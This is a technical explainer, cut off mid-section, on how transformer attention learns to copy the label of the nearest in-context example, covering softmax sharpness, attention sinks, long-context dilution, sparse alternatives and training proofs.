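# How transformers learn to copy the nearest example, and what happens when it misleads them

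## The nearest-neighbour rule and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task from instructions or worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Because a language model predicts how a text continues, a user can write out a few solved cases, add an unsolved one, and let the model complete it. Each solved case, an input paired with its label or answer, is called a demonstration, and the unsolved input is called the query.

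Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, usually with 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with more. They deliberately defined in-context learning to include both learning a new task from the demonstrations and merely recognising a task the model met in training.

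*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) gives a small prompt of this kind, with three demonstrations of labelling product reviews "great" or "terrible". One reviewer gives the software firm Symantec zero stars, another writes "This player is not worth any price," and a third has had no complaints about the player so far. The query is "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price."

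The query closely resembles the second review in wording and meaning. One simple way to answer is therefore to find that review and repeat its label, without working out what the labels mean. Statisticians have studied this procedure since the 1950s.

### One neighbour or several

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, describe the simplest form of the rule, which gives a new point the label of the nearest labelled point. They proved that, with unlimited labelled points, the rule's error rate is at most twice the Bayes error, the lowest rate any method could reach on the same data. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, interpreted this as meaning that half of the classification information in an infinite sample is contained in the nearest neighbour. The guarantee does not carry over to a prompt with a dozen demonstrations, because it assumes an infinite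 sample, but it explains why such a crude rule is often hard to beat.

Write the demonstrations as pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, where each $x_i$ is a vector (a list of numbers that stands for the input) and $y_i$ is its label, and write the query as $x_q$. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, or 1-NN, returns the label $y_{i^*}$, where

$$i^* = \operatorname{argmin}_i \|x_q - x_i\|.$$

The K-nearest-neighbour rule, or K-NN, returns the majority label among the K demonstrations closest to the query. If the two possible labels are +1 and −1, the majority label is the sign of the sum of those K labels. An even K can produce a tie, which Wu and Cao (2026) count as an abstention in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*.

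Five points are enough for the rules to give different answers. All the vectors in the table, including the query, have length one, so $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a\cdot b$, where $a\cdot b$ is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The point nearest the query is therefore also the one with the largest dot product with it.

| Point | Dot product with the query | Distance from the query | Label |
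|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | +1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.63 | −1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.77 | −1 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.26 | +1 |
| E | 0.1 | 1.34 | −1 |

1-NN returns +1, the label of A. With K = 2 the vote is tied, and with K = 3 the points B and C outvote A, so the answer is −1. Which answer is correct depends on whether A's label is right. If it is a mistake, the larger vote corrects for it, but if A sits just inside a small region of true +1 points, the larger vote mislabels that region as −1.

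### How attention averages labels

A transformer is a neural network built around attention, an operation that lets the computation at one position in a text use information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The network represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. An attention head, one unit that performs the operation, multiplies these vectors by learned matrices. This produces a query vector at the position receiving information, and a key vector and a value vector at each position that might supply it. The head compares the query with each key and passes on the corresponding value if the match is good.

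The head takes the dot product of the query vector with every key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key; without this division the products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. The result is a similarity score $s_i$ for each position $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)},$$

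and the head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Nothing in this mentions demonstrations or labels. But suppose that training has arranged the matrices so that the keys encode the inputs of the demonstrations, the values encode their labels, and the query vector encodes the new input. The output is then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i,$$

an average of the labels in which similar inputs count for more. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, study almost exactly this formula. In their version the query's own position also takes a share of the weight. Its label slot holds a zero, so that share pulls the output towards zero but cannot change its sign.

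With the dot products in the table as scores, the five weights are 0.27, 0.25, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.12. The weighted average of the labels is −0.18, so its sign agrees with the three-neighbour vote. Multiplying every score by ten raises A's weight to 0.66 and the average to +0.33, so the sign then agrees with 1-NN. Li and colleagues show more generally that as the multiplier grows without limit, the output converges to the label of the nearest demonstration, provided the query's own position contributes nothing in the limit.

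The agreement with the three-neighbour vote is an accident of these five points. Wu and Cao prove that a single attention layer with fixed weights cannot reproduce K-NN in one step for any odd K from 3 to N − 2. The layer will give the wrong sign on some prompt, even among prompts where the distances from the query are all clearly different. Softmax attention gives the most weight to the top match and steadily less to the rest, whereas a three-neighbour vote needs equal weight on the three nearest items and none on the others.

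These proofs concern a simplified layer in which one vector holds both an input and its label. In real text, the review and its label "terrible" are separate tokens, and the model has to combine information from both before a head can match on the review and copy the label. Language models can do this. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-2, an early language model, with its weights frozen, and found heads that attended to the label of the earlier input nearest to the current one. They liken these to induction heads, which find an earlier match to the current text and copy what followed it.

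### Four ways to the same answer

A model could arrive at the label "terrible" for the query about the player in at least four ways. Nearest-neighbour copying takes the label of the most similar review. Blind copying takes a label from the prompt, such as the most common or the last one, whether or not its input resembles the query. A model might also infer a rule from the whole prompt, here that complaints get "terrible" and praise gets "great", and apply it to the query. Or it might ignore the examples and answer from what its weights already store about complaints after training on a great deal of text. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this in-weights learning.

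When every label in the prompt is correct, all four methods give "terrible", so a perfect test score would not show which one the model had used. Changing the labels helps distinguish the methods, though some changes work much better than others. In the table below, the labels follow the order of the reviews: the Symantec complaint, the close match, the satisfied customer. Blind copying here means repeating the most common label.

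| Labels in the prompt | Nearest-neighbour copying | Blind copying | Rule from the whole prompt | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible, terrible, great (all correct) | terrible | terrible | terrible | terrible |
| great, great, terrible (all reversed) | great | great | great | terrible |
| terrible, great, terrible (close match and satisfied customer mislabelled) | great | terrible | no obvious rule | terrible |

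Lyu and colleagues use the reversed prompt as an illustration, and the model answered "great". In a second prompt they changed only the label of the close match, to "terrible", and the model answered "terrible". They take this as a sign that the model copies from the closest review, and they support the claim with larger experiments. The two prompts alone would not establish it, because changing the label also changed the majority from "great" to "terrible". A model that repeats the most common label would have given the same two answers. A model that had worked out the reversal would also have answered "great" to the reversed prompt.

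The last row is more useful because methods that normally agree give different answers when the nearest example is misleading. Here the closest example supports one answer and everything else supports the other, so the answer "great" is hard to explain unless the model copied the closest example's label. A model that always copied the middle label would also answer "great", so a careful test shuffles the order of the examples.

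Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed why such tests are needed in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, where they replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. They used 12 models and 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. In nearly all the models, performance fell by no more than five percentage points; the average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. The demonstrations still helped because they showed the model what the inputs looked like, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer. But much of the accuracy that people had credited to learning from the examples evidently did not depend on pairing each input with the correct label. However, Min and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random, so few of them can have closely matched the query, and we can learn little from the result about what happens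 when one does.

Mislabelling the close match exposes copying, but it is not a fair test of a model that applies rules, because wrong labels contradict the rule. Chan and colleagues built a test in which every demonstration is labelled correctly. Each item combines two features, A or B with X or W, and the first feature alone decides the label. The model is given AX, AW and BW, then has to label BX. A model that applies the rule gives BX the label that goes with B. A model that compares whole items splits its answers between the two labels, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

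Chan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to use their context, and these models split their answers evenly, as comparison by similarity predicts. When the researchers instead trained the same pattern into the weights, the answers followed the rule completely. They also tested language models on prompts with colour and shape words. A model with 70 billion weights fell between these two results, while one with a billion weights behaved almost exactly like the small transformers that used their context. A finding about copying in a small trained model therefore does not necessarily hold for a large one.

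In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same layout of three shown combinations and a missing fourth, but the model has to build the answer. The prompt defines four endings for made-up words: *-or* for "big", *-il* for "small", *-um* for "one" and *-nak* for "many". It then gives *gib-il-um* for one small gib, *vok-il-nak* for many small voks and *zud-or-um* for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but copying the endings from the big zud gives *wug-or-um*. Every prompt assigns new endings, so the model cannot have memorised the answer during training. About a third of the 17 models they tested preferred the copied form.

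### Similarity inside the model and outside it

In this last test, the big zud shares one feature with the query, but so do the small voks. Yang and colleagues count the zud as the closest example because it shares the feature that comes first in the question. Any test with a misleading neighbour depends on a similar choice about what counts as close, and the model's measure of similarity may be different. A head compares its query vector with keys produced by learned matrices, so two reviews are similar for that head if those matrices place them close together. That might be because of a topic, a tone or a single word. If a model fails to copy from the example that the experimenter calls nearest, it may not be copying at all, or it may be copying from an example that is nearer by its own measure.

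In many applications, a retrieval system applies a different similarity measure before the model runs. It searches a large collection for examples that resemble the query and puts only those into the prompt. In some of their experiments, Lyu and colleagues selected reviews using SimCSE, a separate program that turns sentences into vectors, and then passed those reviews to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. GPT-J's attention heads then weighted the reviews by their own measure of similarity, which can rank them differently from SimCSE's.

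Here, nearest-neighbour copying means only the matching done inside the model. Retrieval makes this copying matter more because it fills the prompt with close matches, so a model inclined to copy nearly always has something to copy from. Copying can mislead the model when the closest example has a wrong answer, when the closest example is correct but the query needs a different answer, or when nothing in the prompt resembles the query.

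## How softmax attention magnifies small differences in similarity

In the five-point example, multiplying every score by ten raised the weight on the nearest point from 0.27 to 0.66 and reversed the answer. This multiplier is the sharpness, β. The score for item $i$ is $s_i = \beta m_i$, where $m_i$ is the similarity between the query and item $i$. As β increases, a head goes from averaging over many labels to nearly copying one.

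A standard attention head has no separate parameter for β. If similarity means the cosine of the angle between the query and a key, their dot product is this cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors, so longer vectors have the same effect as a larger β. The learned matrices set these lengths, so training can sharpen a head's attention by enlarging the matrices.

### The ratio of two weights

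To compare the closest item with a competitor, divide one weight by the other. Both have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\exp(\beta m_1)}{\exp(\beta m_2)} = \exp(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = m_1 - m_2.$$

The ratio depends only on the gap Δ and grows exponentially with β. This is specific to softmax. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts softmax with linear attention, which weights the labels by the raw scores. With linear attention, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a ratio of 1.125 however large the multiplier.

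A large ratio does not guarantee the closest item a large share of the total, because there may be many competitors. If N of them all trail by the same gap, the closest item's weight is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

The table gives the results for 99 competitors that all trail the closest item by 0.1. The last column shows how many such competitors, all with the opposite label, would be needed to outvote it.

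| β | Closest item's weight relative to one competitor | Closest item's share of the total | Competitors needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times | 0.03 | 3 |
| 50 | 148 times | 0.60 | 149 |
| 100 | 22,026 times | 0.996 | 22,027 |

The closest item takes more than half of the total when $N e^{-\beta\Delta}$ is below one, which means that the gap has to exceed

$$\Delta = \frac{\log N}{\beta},$$

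using the natural logarithm. Against 99 competitors this comes to 0.46 at β = 10, 0.092 at β = 50 and 0.046 at β = 100. The logarithm makes large crowds surprisingly cheap to beat: going from a hundred competitors to ten thousand only doubles the gap required.

The last column of the table follows from the weighted average of labels. If the closest item has the label +1 and $k$ competitors have the label −1, the average has the same sign as $1 - k e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which turns negative once $k$ exceeds $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Competitors that share the closest item's label push the average toward that label, so a head can return it even when the closest item has only 3% of the weight. For example, if 49 of the 99 competitors agree with the closest item and 50 disagree at β = 10, the average is +0.017. This has the same sign as the closest item's label, but later layers would have to detect a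 very weak signal.

In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) use the same arithmetic to prove that one attention layer can look up any chosen position in a list. In their construction, the matching position scores at least $3\eta/4$ and every other position at most $\eta/4$, where $\eta$ is a multiplier on the query vector. In a list of $N$ positions, the match receives at least three quarters of the attention weight once $\eta$ reaches $2\log(3N)$, which is about 11 for a hundred positions and 21 for ten thousand. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can implement the nearest-neighbour rule with a size that grows only slowly with input length. Both proofs show that suitable weights exist but don't establish whether training finds them.

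### A poor match can get the same weight as a good one

Adding a constant $c$ to every score changes nothing, because the constant factors out of the numerator and the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{s_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the best demonstration has a similarity of 0.95 to the query and the other 99 have 0.85. At β = 50, the best one gets 0.60 of the weight. If the similarities are 0.15 and 0.05 instead, it still gets 0.60 because the gap is the same. If a prompt contains only software reviews and the query is a sentence about soup, one review will still be the closest match, and a head that compares only the demonstrations would copy its label as firmly as if it were a near-duplicate. The model would have to detect the poor match some other way, perhaps with another head.

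One remedy is to add an extra item that stands for "no match". Give it a fixed similarity of 0.5 and a value of zero. Its score stays put when the demonstrations' scores all rise or fall together, so their absolute level now matters. With the same hundred demonstrations, the weights become:

| β | Good match (0.95 against 0.85): best item | Good match: "no match" | Poor match (0.15 against 0.05): best item | Poor match: "no match" |
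|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.60 | near 0 | near 0 | near 1 |
| 100 | 0.996 | near 0 | near 0 | near 1 |

At β = 50 and above, the extra item works like a switch. At β = 10, it gets less than half of the weight even when every demonstration is a poor match, because the small weights on all hundred demonstrations add up. A "no match" item that works with ten demonstrations may therefore fail with a thousand.

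An extra item with a zero value shrinks the head's output towards zero but doesn't change its sign. The query's own position has the same effect in the formula that Li and colleagues studied. The head has therefore abstained only if later layers treat a tiny output as no answer. An extra item with a nonzero value would instead supply a default answer.

### Attention sinks as a "no match" item

Trained transformers often develop something like this extra item. Many of their heads put a large share of their weight on one fixed position, called an attention sink, whatever the text is about. The sink is usually the first token. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token's key cannot depend on later tokens, so it is a fixed target for every query.

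Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured attention sinks in language models he trained from scratch. A standard model with 124 million weights put 6% of its attention on the first position, averaged over all heads. The value vector there was only 0.42 times as long as those at later positions, so the attention contributed less to the output. At 350 million weights, the share was 11% and the relative length was 0.36.

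Wang then trained counterpart models with a built-in "no match" item, an extra key with a learned score and a value of zero. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has the same feature. In the model with 124 million weights, attention to the first position fell to 0.5% and its value vector returned to normal length, which is good evidence that the first token had been serving as the "no match" item. The extra item's share of attention rose with model size, from 12% at 10 million weights to 54% at 350 million. In the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss, the share was between 34% and 48%.

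The extra item also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant material. When Wang added moderate interference to the shortest value vectors, prediction loss rose by 0.110 in the standard 124-million-weight model and by 0.021 in the model with the extra item. The loss rose less in the second model because it put less attention on the corrupted positions, 20% instead of 36%.

In other experiments, an extra item replaced the first token less completely. *Softpick* (2025) compares several forms of attention by their sink rate, the percentage of heads that put heavy weight on the first token. The rate was 48% with ordinary softmax, 24% with an extra item whose score stayed fixed at zero, and 19% with the learned extra item from gpt-oss.

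There is also a theoretical reason to expect sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers tasks in which a model must do nothing until a trigger appears in the text, then compute something. Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head that should contribute nothing must still place its weight somewhere harmless. Small models trained on such a task developed sinks, although one head in a larger network did not. When the experimenters replaced softmax with an operation that allows all-zero weights, the sinks disappeared.

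Some sinks do something other than indicate "no match". *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates sinks with value vectors near zero, which let a head do nothing, from sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, which broadcast information to the rest of the text. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes a related account in which the sink adds nearly the same vector to every output. When researchers gave GPT-2 an explicit learned key and value for this purpose, the sinks went away. This kind of sink is more like the extra item with a default answer than the one with a value of zero.

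These results show that many heads can put their attention on a sink instead of reading from the context. But the results are averages over heads, mostly on ordinary text, so they do not establish that a head that matches demonstrations moves its weight to a sink when no demonstration fits. Testing that would require comparing the same head's attention on prompts with and without a good match.

### Near-ties

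A very sharp head can be unstable when two demonstrations are almost equally similar to the query. Suppose that they have the labels +1 and −1, and that everything else has negligible weight. The weighted average of the labels is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{e^{\beta\Delta} - 1}{e^{\beta\Delta} + 1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}\right),$$

where Δ is the first demonstration's lead. If a change of wording turns a lead of 0.01 into a deficit of 0.01, the average changes sign at any β. At β = 10 it moves only from +0.05 to −0.05, so the head was close to undecided both times. At β = 500 it moves from +0.99 to −0.99. Greater sharpness does not make the ranking more reliable, but it does make the answer look more certain.

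The earlier query about the player, half praise and half complaint about the price, shows how this could happen. The complaint resembles the closest review, while the praise has something in common with the satisfied customer's review. Emphasizing the praise more would move the query vector towards that review, and at some point the copied label would switch from "terrible" to "great". Rewording the query matters most when the two closest demonstrations resemble it for different reasons. If they are near-duplicates, rewording raises or lowers both similarities together, and the difference between them hardly changes.

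How sharp a head must be to separate its top items depends on how many competitors lie at each distance from the winner. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this into a formula. For every gap $t$, they count the items within $t$ of the top similarity, including the top item itself, and call this number $N(t)$. The sharpness at which the head begins to pick out a winner is of the order of

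$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

Suppose that, out of a hundred items, the runner-up trails the best match by 0.01 and the other 98 trail it by 0.1. The runner-up gives $\log 2 / 0.01$, or 69, and the other 98 give $\log 100 / 0.1$, or 46. The runner-up is therefore a greater obstacle than the 98 more distant items combined. Raising β from 50 to 100 cuts the combined weight of those 98 from 0.29 to 0.003, but the runner-up's weight stays at 0.27.

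Increasing β cannot break an exact tie for the top score. Hayase and Karakida found such ties, up to numerical precision, in about 7% to 9% of the attention patterns they examined in Qwen-7B-Chat, an open-weight language model, and in 3% to 6% of those in small GPT-style models. They examined patterns over the tokens of ordinary long documents, so the frequency among demonstrations in a prompt may be quite different.

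Near-ties also become more likely when vectors have many entries. The dot product of two random vectors of length one is a sum of small positive and negative terms that largely cancel. It averages zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for vectors with $d$ entries, which is 0.1 for $d = 100$ and 0.01 for $d = 10{,}000$. Among a hundred random items, the highest dot product exceeds the second highest by about a third of that deviation, or 0.036 for $d = 100$ and 0.0036 for $d = 10{,}000$. At β = 50, these gaps give weight ratios of about 6 and 1.2.

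Learned vectors are not random, so this calculation is only a guide. The bunching can also be useful, and Bhattamishra and colleagues rely on it in their lookup construction, because N nearly orthogonal vectors can fit in a space whose dimension grows only with log N. The irrelevant items then all have about the same low similarity to the query, while the true match has a much higher one. But when there is no true match, chance differences among the bunched items determine which label a sharp head copies.

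### Longer contexts spread the weights out

Softmax can also fail in the opposite way, by giving too little weight to an item that really is the best match. If β and the gap stay the same while N grows, $N e^{-\beta\Delta}$ eventually becomes large and the closest item's weight falls towards zero. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version. If all the scores stay within a range of width $D$, the largest possible weight satisfies

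$$w_{\max} \le \frac{e^{D}}{N}.$$

If scores differ by at most D, the top item contributes at most $e^{D}$ times as much to the sum as the lowest one, and the sum has N items. The researchers also show that a transformer with a finite vocabulary keeps its scores within such a range, however long the text. Every softmax head that attends to the whole text must therefore eventually spread out its attention as the text gets longer.

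The effect appeared in a single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but its accuracy fell to 81.3% at 256 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384.

Some heads would need an extremely long prompt before the theorem limited them in practice. The researchers also measured the range of scores in two of Google's open-weight Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average range in Gemma 2B was 5.7. A head with that range could give the top token only 7% of its weight, even if all the other tokens had the lowest score. The widest range in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which in the same ideal case is enough to pick out one token among trillions. The theorem applies to both heads, but in an ordinary prompt it would limit only the first. For a head with the wider range, tokens that score nearly as high as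 the match are a bigger problem than the length of the prompt.

The proposed remedy, adaptive temperature, measures how spread out a head's weights are and raises β when they are too diffuse. Without retraining, it raised the trained head's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. These gains are small partly because the head sometimes gives the wrong item the top score, and raising β then gives that item even more weight. The team had more success when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature, which improved its results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. They still call the method ad hoc and recommend exploring alternatives to softmax.

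Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed the same spreading in a more realistic task. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights to read 256 documents and name the one that answers a question. On one set of web-search questions, the model chose correctly 95.8% of the time from 500 documents but 0.2% of the time from 10,000 (about a million tokens).

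In the layer where the answer starts to form, the correct document supplied 91% of the attention output with 500 documents and 1% with 10,000. The total size of the output shrank by only 36%, so the layer was still passing on a strong signal, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents.

The researchers name this dilution as the main cause of the collapse, but the ranking also got worse. At least one head in the layer gave the correct document the top score for 98% of the questions with 500 documents, 33% with 5,000 and 8% with 10,000. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range. Its attention can't be inspected, so dilution is only a plausible explanation there.

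### Raising sharpness with length

By the formula for the closest item's weight, βΔ has to rise by as much as log N does to keep that weight constant as N grows. For example, if the gap Δ is 0.1 and β is 50, the closest item gets 0.60 of the weight against 99 competitors. Keeping that share against 9,900 competitors requires raising β to about 96.

A method called Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, builds this in by setting β to $s \log N$, where $s$ is a learned number. The closest item's weight becomes

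$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}},$$

and it no longer collapses if $s\Delta$ is greater than one. The required gap is then $1/s$, whatever the length of the context.

When Gollapudi and colleagues raised β in their document task, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search system built on the same base model. Adding a "no match" item instead raised accuracy to only 2.5%. Such an item lets a head reduce its output when the matches are weak, but it cannot restore the weight the correct document has lost to thousands of others. Reducing N worked about as well as raising β, with accuracy of 18.8% when the model kept only the 256 highest-scoring documents for its later layers.

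The same problem arises with labelled examples. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a model that predicts a missing entry in a table from labelled rows in its context, and reports that the spreading of weights makes it hard to use more rows than the model was trained on. The model also adjusts the sharpness, which changes the architecture less than replacing softmax would.

Making β proportional to log N suits the case where one item leads and all the rest trail by a fixed gap. If the number of close competitors changes with length, Hayase and Karakida's formula gives a different rule. They tested rules in which β grows as a power of log N. Qwen-7B-Chat, running on texts beyond its training length, predicted best with a power of about 2 to 2.5. In a GPT-style model with 124 million weights that learned a separate β for each length, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5. A single rule may not suit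 all the heads of one model. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, let each head learn its own scaling and found markedly different patterns.

*SharpDraft* (2026) applies the idea to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The larger model accepts fewer drafts as the text gets longer. The paper distinguishes two possible reasons: more items compete for attention, and the gap between the top items and the rest shrinks. It derives a scaling rule to keep the top items' share of attention steady. The distinction also matters for copying, because a rule based only on length cannot correct for a smaller gap.

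### Replacing softmax

A different approach is to give weak competitors no weight. Vasylenko and colleagues use a family of functions called α-entmax, which includes softmax as a limiting case but otherwise gives zero weight to every item that scores below a threshold, which depends on the scores. The simplest member, sparsemax, subtracts the threshold from each score, keeps what is positive and chooses the threshold so that the weights sum to one. An item whose score leads all the others by at least one gets all the weight. At β = 10 and a similarity gap of 0.1, the lead is exactly one, so sparsemax gives the closest item a weight of 1 whether it has 99 competitors or a million, while softmax gave it 0.03 with 99.

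When several items are relevant, there is a risk of cutting off too many, so Vasylenko and colleagues added a learned sharpness that varies with length and content. They tested it on associative recall, a synthetic task in which the model has to return what the context paired with a given key. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model was 95.3% accurate on sequences of about 65,000. However, an exact match is easier to distinguish from the other items than a review that is only similar.

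Making the weights sparse does not solve the problem of a poor best match. In α-entmax the threshold moves with the scores, so similarities of 0.15 and 0.05 still produce the same weights as 0.95 and 0.85. To distinguish the two cases, a function has to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. Softpick does this, and one head using it attended to nothing in one sample text but to specific tokens in two others. However, Veličković and colleagues warn that without normalisation it is much harder for a head to rank items against each other, and copying the nearest label depends on that ranking.

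## How training produces a model that copies the nearest label

An attention head can copy the nearest label if its weights have the right values, but they don't have those values when training starts. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the model's error. Li and colleagues prove that, in one simplified setting, gradient descent turns a single attention layer into a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

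### Training on the nearest label

In their task, the inputs of the N demonstrations and the query are random points spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each demonstration has the label +1 or −1, and a separate coin flip decides which. The labels have no connection with the inputs, so there is no rule for the model to infer. The target for every prompt is the label of the demonstration nearest the query, $y_{i^*}$. The loss is half the squared difference between the model's output and this target, averaged over all possible prompts:

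$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y_{i^*})^2\big].$$

The output $\hat y$ is the weighted average of labels described in the first section, and training adjusts only the matrix that produces the similarity scores. Each position in the prompt holds $d$ entries for the input, one for the label and one for a marker that equals 1 at the query and 0 elsewhere. The matrix therefore has $(d+2)^2$ entries, or 324 when $d = 16$.

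The labels drop out of the problem first. The scores do not depend on them at the start of training, and Li and colleagues show that this never changes. Since the product of two different coin flips averages zero, expanding the square leaves

$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-w_{i^*})^2 + \sum_{i \ne i^*} w_i^2\Big].$$

The loss reaches zero only if the nearest demonstration has all the attention weight. A model that spreads its attention evenly over 16 demonstrations has a loss of 0.47.

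Symmetry then keeps nearly all of the matrix's entries at zero. Rotating all the inputs together does not change their dot products, and the rotated prompt is exactly as likely as the original, so the average update cannot favour any direction on the sphere. The only matrices that treat all directions alike are multiples of the identity matrix, which scale every entry of a vector by the same number. The entries that would link the inputs, labels and marker to each other start at zero and stay there.

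Only two numbers are left to train. One is the sharpness β, which scales the similarities. The other, written κ here, lowers the score that the query gives to its own position. With $m_i$ for the similarity between the query and demonstration $i$, the output is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i e^{\beta m_i}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{\beta m_i} + e^{\beta - \kappa}}.$$

κ is necessary because the query's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value, while its own label slot holds a zero. If the nearest demonstration has a similarity of 0.8, β is 50 and κ is zero, the query's own position gets about 22,000 times as much weight as that demonstration, and the output is close to zero. Raising β alone makes this worse. If κ also grows and stays far enough above β, the query's own position gets almost no weight, the nearest demonstration gets nearly all of it, and the loss approaches zero.

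Even with only two numbers to adjust, the loss is nonconvex, so gradient descent could in principle stall at a poor setting. Li and colleagues prove that it does not stall if κ starts large enough, every other entry of the matrix starts at zero, and N is at least of the order of $\sqrt{d}\log d$. Under these conditions κ rises throughout training, and β keeps rising behind it. The growth may be slow, since the proof guarantees only that it is at least logarithmic in the number of training steps.

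### New test data and the margin

A model trained on evenly spread inputs and random labels might fail on anything more realistic. Li and colleagues therefore consider test prompts in which the inputs may cluster and the labels may depend on them. They require only that the inputs still have length one and that no label exceeds some size $R$. After $K$ training steps, the average squared difference between the output and the nearest label is at most a constant times

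$$\inf_{\delta}\Big\{R^2N^2K^{-c\delta} + R^2\,P(\text{lead} < \delta)\Big\},$$

where $c$ depends on N and $d$. The lead is the amount by which the nearest demonstration beats every demonstration with a different label, measured in squared distance. For vectors of length one, this is twice the margin in similarity. Demonstrations that share the nearest one's label do not count as competitors.

The first term covers prompts with a lead of at least δ. As expected from softmax, a competitor's relative weight shrinks exponentially with β. If β grows with the logarithm of $K$, that exponential becomes a power of $K$. Doubling the lead squares the factor $K^{-c\delta}$, so a factor of 1/100 becomes 1/10,000. The second term is the probability of a near-tie, which more training does not reduce for a given δ. If every test prompt has a lead above some fixed amount, this term disappears and the trained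 layer converges to the nearest-neighbour rule, even if the test data differ from the training data in other ways.

The proof assumes a special starting point, but Li and colleagues also ran simulations in which single attention layers started from random weights and still converged to the nearest-neighbour rule on the training data. The prompts contained 16, 32 or 64 demonstrations, with inputs of 8 or 16 dimensions. Training took 2,000 passes through 10,000 prompts, with a weight update after every 128 prompts. The layers converged more slowly with more demonstrations or more dimensions, probably because both make near-ties more common.

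They also tested the layers on prompts from a different distribution, all with a lead of at least 0.1. The error on these prompts fell much faster than the training loss, because the evenly spread training prompts include near-ties, which the test prompts exclude.

The theorem shows that gradient descent can find the nearest-neighbour rule when the training target is always the nearest example's label. Ordinary training data contain no such target. A language model learns to predict the next token, and copying from a similar example reduces its loss only if similar examples tend to have the same continuation. If the query's true label were also random, with two equally likely values, copying would be right half the time and the model would gain nothing by learning it.

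### Data that reward copying

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated which data make copying worthwhile. They trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training prompt consisted of eight drawings, each followed by its label, and a ninth drawing for the model to label. In most experiments, every character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore give the right answer by memorising the labels or, if the same character appeared earlier in the prompt, by copying its label from there.

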